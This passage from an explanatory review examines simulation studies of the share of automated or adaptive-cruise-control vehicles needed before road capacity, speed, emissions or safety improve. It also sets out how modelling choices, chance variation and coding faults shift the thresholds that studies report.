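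In another simulation that Aittoniemi covers, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested ACC shares from 5% to 60%. Fuel use was highest at 40%, but delay kept rising, reaching 136% above its all-human level at 60%. Automated vehicles can also increase speed while making traffic less safe. When the Federal Highway Administration simulated city traffic in Madison, Wisconsin, a high share of automated vehicles raised speed by about 80% and roughly tripled conflicts.

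### What moves a threshold

The break-even share for capacity depends mainly on the gaps that modellers assume. Many simulations have automated vehicles follow every type of vehicle more closely than human drivers do, so under the headway formula capacity cannot fall at any share.

*Future Effective Capacity* (Grahn, Silverstein and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Federal Highway Administration, describes one such simulation by Carrone and colleagues. Automated vehicles kept a gap of 1.0 second and human drivers kept 1.3 seconds. Throughput rose by 8% when automated vehicles made up 50% of traffic, by 14% at 75% and by 30% at 100%. The gain at full automation matches the ratio of the two gaps, 1.3 / 1.0.

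Grahn and colleagues estimate that ACC increases capacity at headways below about 1.2 to 1.5 seconds and reduces it at longer ones. Real ACC systems have settings both above and below this threshold. The international standard for ACC sets the default gap between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds but permits shorter settings, so the effect on capacity may depend on how many drivers change the default. In a road test with eight drivers, average headways were 17% longer with ACC in free-flowing traffic, 26% longer near capacity and 40% longer in congestion.

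Systems that use radio links usually need a higher share of equipped vehicles to show a benefit, because both vehicles in a pair must have the link. Shladover has estimated that 70% of vehicles must communicate to get half the benefit of full adoption. The earlier p² rule for randomly ordered vehicles gives 71%.

Clustering lowers the break-even share. With the clustering intensity O from the earlier headway model, it becomes

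break-even share = (p\* − O) / (1 − O)

If the threshold share is 50% when vehicles are in random order, a grouping intensity of 0.2 lowers it to 37.5%, and an intensity of 0.5 lowers it to zero. Two simulations with identical vehicles can therefore produce different thresholds if only one releases the vehicles in groups.

Whether a threshold appears can depend on traffic demand. Mattas and colleagues simulated automated vehicles with a gap of 1.6 seconds on a multi-lane road with ramps and estimated carbon dioxide emissions. At peak-hour demand, emissions rose by 2% to 6% at shares of 60% and above. With 20% more traffic, they rose by 2% to 11% at shares above 35%. With 20% less traffic, they fell by about 2% at shares of 70% and above.

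Ramps affect the results because they force vehicles to interact. *Autonomous Vehicles in the Traffic Ecosystem* (Butilă, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) cites an on-ramp simulation in which delay rose by about 4% at an automated share of 10%, 7% at 25% and 18% at 50%. On the simulated freeway without ramps described earlier, the share had almost no effect on speed. But layout alone doesn't explain the differences between studies. A 2025 study by He and colleagues, also cited in that review, found that automated vehicles made merging areas safer at shares above 20%, whereas late-responding vehicles did growing harm in the ramp simulation by Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues.

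Most capacity simulations leave out lane changes by automated vehicles or model them with the rules for human drivers. Aittoniemi expects real automated vehicles to be more cautious, which would raise the break-even share wherever many vehicles have to merge. Single-lane models also leave out drivers who would cut into long gaps from other lanes. Li and colleagues had to abandon road tests of the longest ACC setting because too many drivers cut in.

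### Four driving rules in one model

Published simulations usually differ in several assumptions at once, so comparing them can't isolate any one of these causes. In the 2026 preprint *Behavior-rule dependence of capacity gains and hysteresis suppression*, Yagyu changed only the rule that automated vehicles follow.

The model is a cellular automaton. It divides a circular, single-lane road into 7.5-metre cells that can each hold one vehicle, and it advances in one-second steps. At each step, a human driver speeds up by one cell per second, to a maximum of five (135 km/h), and slows if the vehicle ahead is too close. The driver then has a 50% chance of slowing by one more cell per second for no reason. Finally, all vehicles move at once.

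Automated vehicles never slow at random, and under the basic rule this is their only difference from human drivers. The other three rules are the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with published human settings and a 1.6-second gap, adaptive cruise control (ACC) with a 1.1-second gap, and cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) with a 0.6-second gap. The same safety limit overrides all four rules. The table shows the results converted to vehicles per hour.

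| Automated share | Basic rule | IDM, human settings | ACC | CACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,180 | 1,200 | 1,190 | 1,200 |
| 25% | 1,400 | 960 | 1,360 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 1,700 | 950 | 1,580 | 1,710 |
| 75% | 2,170 | 970 | 1,870 | 2,190 |
| 100% | 2,990 | 990 | 2,200 | 2,990 |

The choice of rule alone determines whether automation increases capacity. Under three of the rules, capacity is higher at every share tested, but under the IDM it drops by about a fifth and never recovers.

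Yagyu then doubled the IDM's acceleration and comfortable braking, and the capacity loss became a gain of about 18% at full automation. This raised the acceleration from 0.73 to 1.46 m/s², about the range researchers have used for ordinary human drivers. Halving the time gap without changing acceleration or braking reduced capacity further, because the vehicles couldn't adjust their speed quickly enough to hold the shorter gap.

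The IDM result depends as much on the grid as on the driving rule. In steady traffic, acceleration and braking drop out of the IDM equations, and a gap of 1.6 seconds would allow more than 1,700 vehicles per hour. The simulation's lower figure of 990 must come from speed fluctuations and the coarse steps in time and distance. Yagyu also attributes the identical results of CACC and the basic rule at full automation to the grid, where the common safety limit determined the speed of both.

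The gains under the other rules are exaggerated because the simulated human drivers perform so poorly. They slow at random every other second on average and achieve only about 1,190 vehicles per hour, little more than half the peak flows measured on real roads, so nearly any steady vehicle would improve the flow. The experiment shows convincingly that the choice of rule can reverse the result, but its percentages do not forecast the effect on real traffic.

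In a further experiment with the same kind of model, Yagyu found a different threshold. The experiment measured hysteresis, meaning that flow at a given density depends on whether the traffic started evenly spaced or in a jam. To produce this effect, Yagyu made human drivers slow to restart, with a 75% chance of staying stopped in each second after stopping. The largest difference in flow between the two starting conditions changed little up to an automated share of 40%. Compared with all-human traffic, the difference was 14% smaller at a 60% share and 39% smaller at 80%, and it disappeared at 100%.

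Automated vehicles that follow the basic rule raise capacity at a much lower share of traffic than is needed to make recovery from jams much faster. Slow recovery disappears at full automation because these vehicles are designed to always restart promptly. Yagyu suspects that the improvement would begin at a lower share if vehicles could change lanes, but has not tested this.

### Different vehicles and different data

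Lyu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between published studies to the kind of automated vehicle each one covers. Studies that assume radio links, short gaps within platoons or controllers designed to damp traffic waves tend to report higher capacity or greater stability. Studies of commercial ACC and other vehicles already on the road find long gaps, delayed responses and growing disturbances. Both sets of findings may be correct for the vehicles studied, even though both kinds of vehicle are called "automated".

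Even studies of existing vehicles can disagree because their data were recorded in different places. When Lyu and colleagues estimated how hard human drivers prefer to brake, the estimates clustered around two values, which largely matched two data sets from different driving environments. If a modeller took human settings from one data set and automated settings from the other, some of the difference between the two types of vehicle would come from the driving environments.

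### What the reviews conclude

Aittoniemi searched for studies of automated vehicles without radio links on motorways and found only 13 relevant simulations among 2,208 search results. Throughput rose mainly when automated vehicles kept gaps below 1.2 seconds. The simulated human drivers kept gaps of about 0.9 to 1.3 seconds, so this result largely follows from the fact that shorter gaps let more vehicles through per hour. At automated shares of 20% to 25%, capacity changed by roughly −8% to +4%, depending on the gap. At full automation, it rose by 10% to 15% with short gaps and fell by 22% to 40% with long ones.

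Simulations with settings measured on commercial ACC cars gave worse results. The flow out of a queue fell by 7% to 18% when about half the vehicles had ACC and by 21% to 36% when all did. These losses occurred across gaps from 1.0 to 2.25 seconds, so the long gaps may not be the only cause. Only two of the 13 simulations used fully calibrated ACC settings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the tests of ACC cars in a row also suggest that ACC reduces flow.

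Aittoniemi also doubts that driverless cars will keep very short gaps, because their makers will be liable for crashes. A United Nations recommendation for automated lane keeping already specifies a gap of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. The review concludes that automation without radio links may help the equipped vehicles in light traffic but will probably reduce efficiency in heavy traffic.

In the simulations covered by Grahn and colleagues, capacity begins to improve when automated vehicles make up anywhere from 20% to 70% of traffic. Raju and Farah reviewed more than 1,000 microsimulation studies and found consistent gains above 30%. Grahn and colleagues conclude that, in theory, automated vehicles are likely to help once they reach 20% to 30% of traffic, and that any losses below that will be small. They also warn that real ACC reacts more slowly and keeps longer headways than most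 simulations assume, so the 30% figure does not apply to vehicles now on sale, and capacity could fall in practice.

Talebpour and Mahmassani report a flow of 2,500 vehicles per lane per hour at a 90% share of automated vehicles. A flow at one share doesn't show where gains begin or end, so this figure doesn't establish a threshold, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

*Analysis of Impact on Mixed Traffic Flow with Automated Vehicle Using Meta-analysis* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, South Korea, 2023) pooled simulated average speeds on roads without traffic lights from 14 papers, chosen from 92 collected. The effect size is the change in speed divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread between runs.

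| Automated share | Results pooled | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 4 | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.2) |
| 25% to 50% | 23 | 1.3 (−1.3 to 4.0) |
| 75% to 100% | 23 | 4.1 (0.5 to 7.7) |
| 100% | 25 | 6.8 (3.3 to 10.3) |

Jeong and colleagues found a significant improvement in speed once automated vehicles made up 75% of traffic. This threshold marks where the pooled gain becomes distinguishable from zero, which is different from the share at which automated vehicles begin to raise speed. The estimates are positive at every share, but at low shares the studies disagree too much to rule out a loss. The gain could also become detectable below 75%, because they excluded all results for shares from 50% to 75% on suspicion of publication bias.

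The effect sizes are hard to translate into time saved. In one pair of results, speeds of 94.54 and 94.48 km/h are half a standard deviation apart because the simulated runs hardly varied, but no driver would notice the difference. Where papers gave no standard deviation, the researchers used one from similar studies. They also counted several results from the same paper separately. More than 95% of the variation in each group came from differences between studies, so the pooled average is a poor estimate for any particular road.

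Butilă and colleagues reviewed 51 studies from 2016 to 2025, including studies of connected vehicles and city networks. They report that conflicts may rise at shares below 40% and that clear safety gains appear above 75% to 80%. For capacity, they say a meaningful gain across a network usually requires at least 20% to 30%, but also that gains often emerge only beyond 30% to 60%. These ranges overlap so little because the studies cover different roads and vehicles, and the reviewers deliberately did not average the results.

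### Judging a reported threshold

A study can't locate a threshold more precisely than the gap between the shares of automated vehicles it tests. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues tested no shares between 10% and 30%. Yagyu reports hysteresis results in steps of 20 percentage points, which are too coarse to distinguish a threshold of 45% from one of 60%. The Chinese study of reserved lanes avoided this problem by using steps of one percentage point near each share where the effect changed sign.

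Small differences in simulated capacity can be due to chance. In the Yagyu experiments, runs without automated vehicles should all give the same capacity, but their averages differ by up to about 25 vehicles per hour, even with 16 random starts for each. The loss of about 240 vehicles per hour at a 50% share under the IDM's human settings is clearly real. The gain at the same share after doubling acceleration and braking is only about 30, so it is uncertain whether capacity at 50% had already risen above its value without automated vehicles.

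The problem is more serious in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025), which simulates a junction and describes a "critical threshold" near 60% automated vehicles, beyond which gains stabilise. But full automation raised throughput by only 0.4%, or about 0.2 vehicles per minute, while the standard deviation across 20 runs was 7 vehicles per minute. Detecting a difference that small would take on the order of 10,000 runs at each share of automated vehicles. Safety violations fell most at a 40% share.

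The claimed 60% threshold is based partly on a chart that rescales several measures from 0 to 100. If the lowest result on each measure becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100, a measure that varies by 1% appears to change as much as one that varies by 50%. The original units are therefore a better guide than a combined score.

Running a simulation more times doesn't correct for unrealistic simulated drivers. A simple check is whether the simulation reaches a plausible capacity when all the drivers are human. Neither the cellular automaton nor the Jakarta toll-road study passes it. The settings for automated vehicles should come from measurements of the type of vehicle the study is meant to represent. Simulated human drivers should also vary, and Chen and colleagues recommend letting the gap they leave depend on the kind of vehicle ahead.

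Modellers also need to check their simulations of mixed traffic for programming errors. Yagyu found that a common way of giving automated vehicles shorter gaps works when every vehicle is automated but fails when some have human drivers. The follower moves into the cell that the vehicle ahead is about to leave, but a human driver may stay there. At an automated share of 20%, vehicles occupied the same cell in 2,515 of 3,000 time steps. This fault lets vehicles pack together impossibly tightly, so any capacity gain in an affected simulation is meaningless.

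Finally, a paper's summary may be more definite than its results justify, as with the peak in risk that Zhang and colleagues report. The introduction to Butilă and colleagues' review presents delays of 4% to 18% at low and moderate shares of automated vehicles as a finding of the reviewed evidence, but these figures all come from the single on-ramp simulation.
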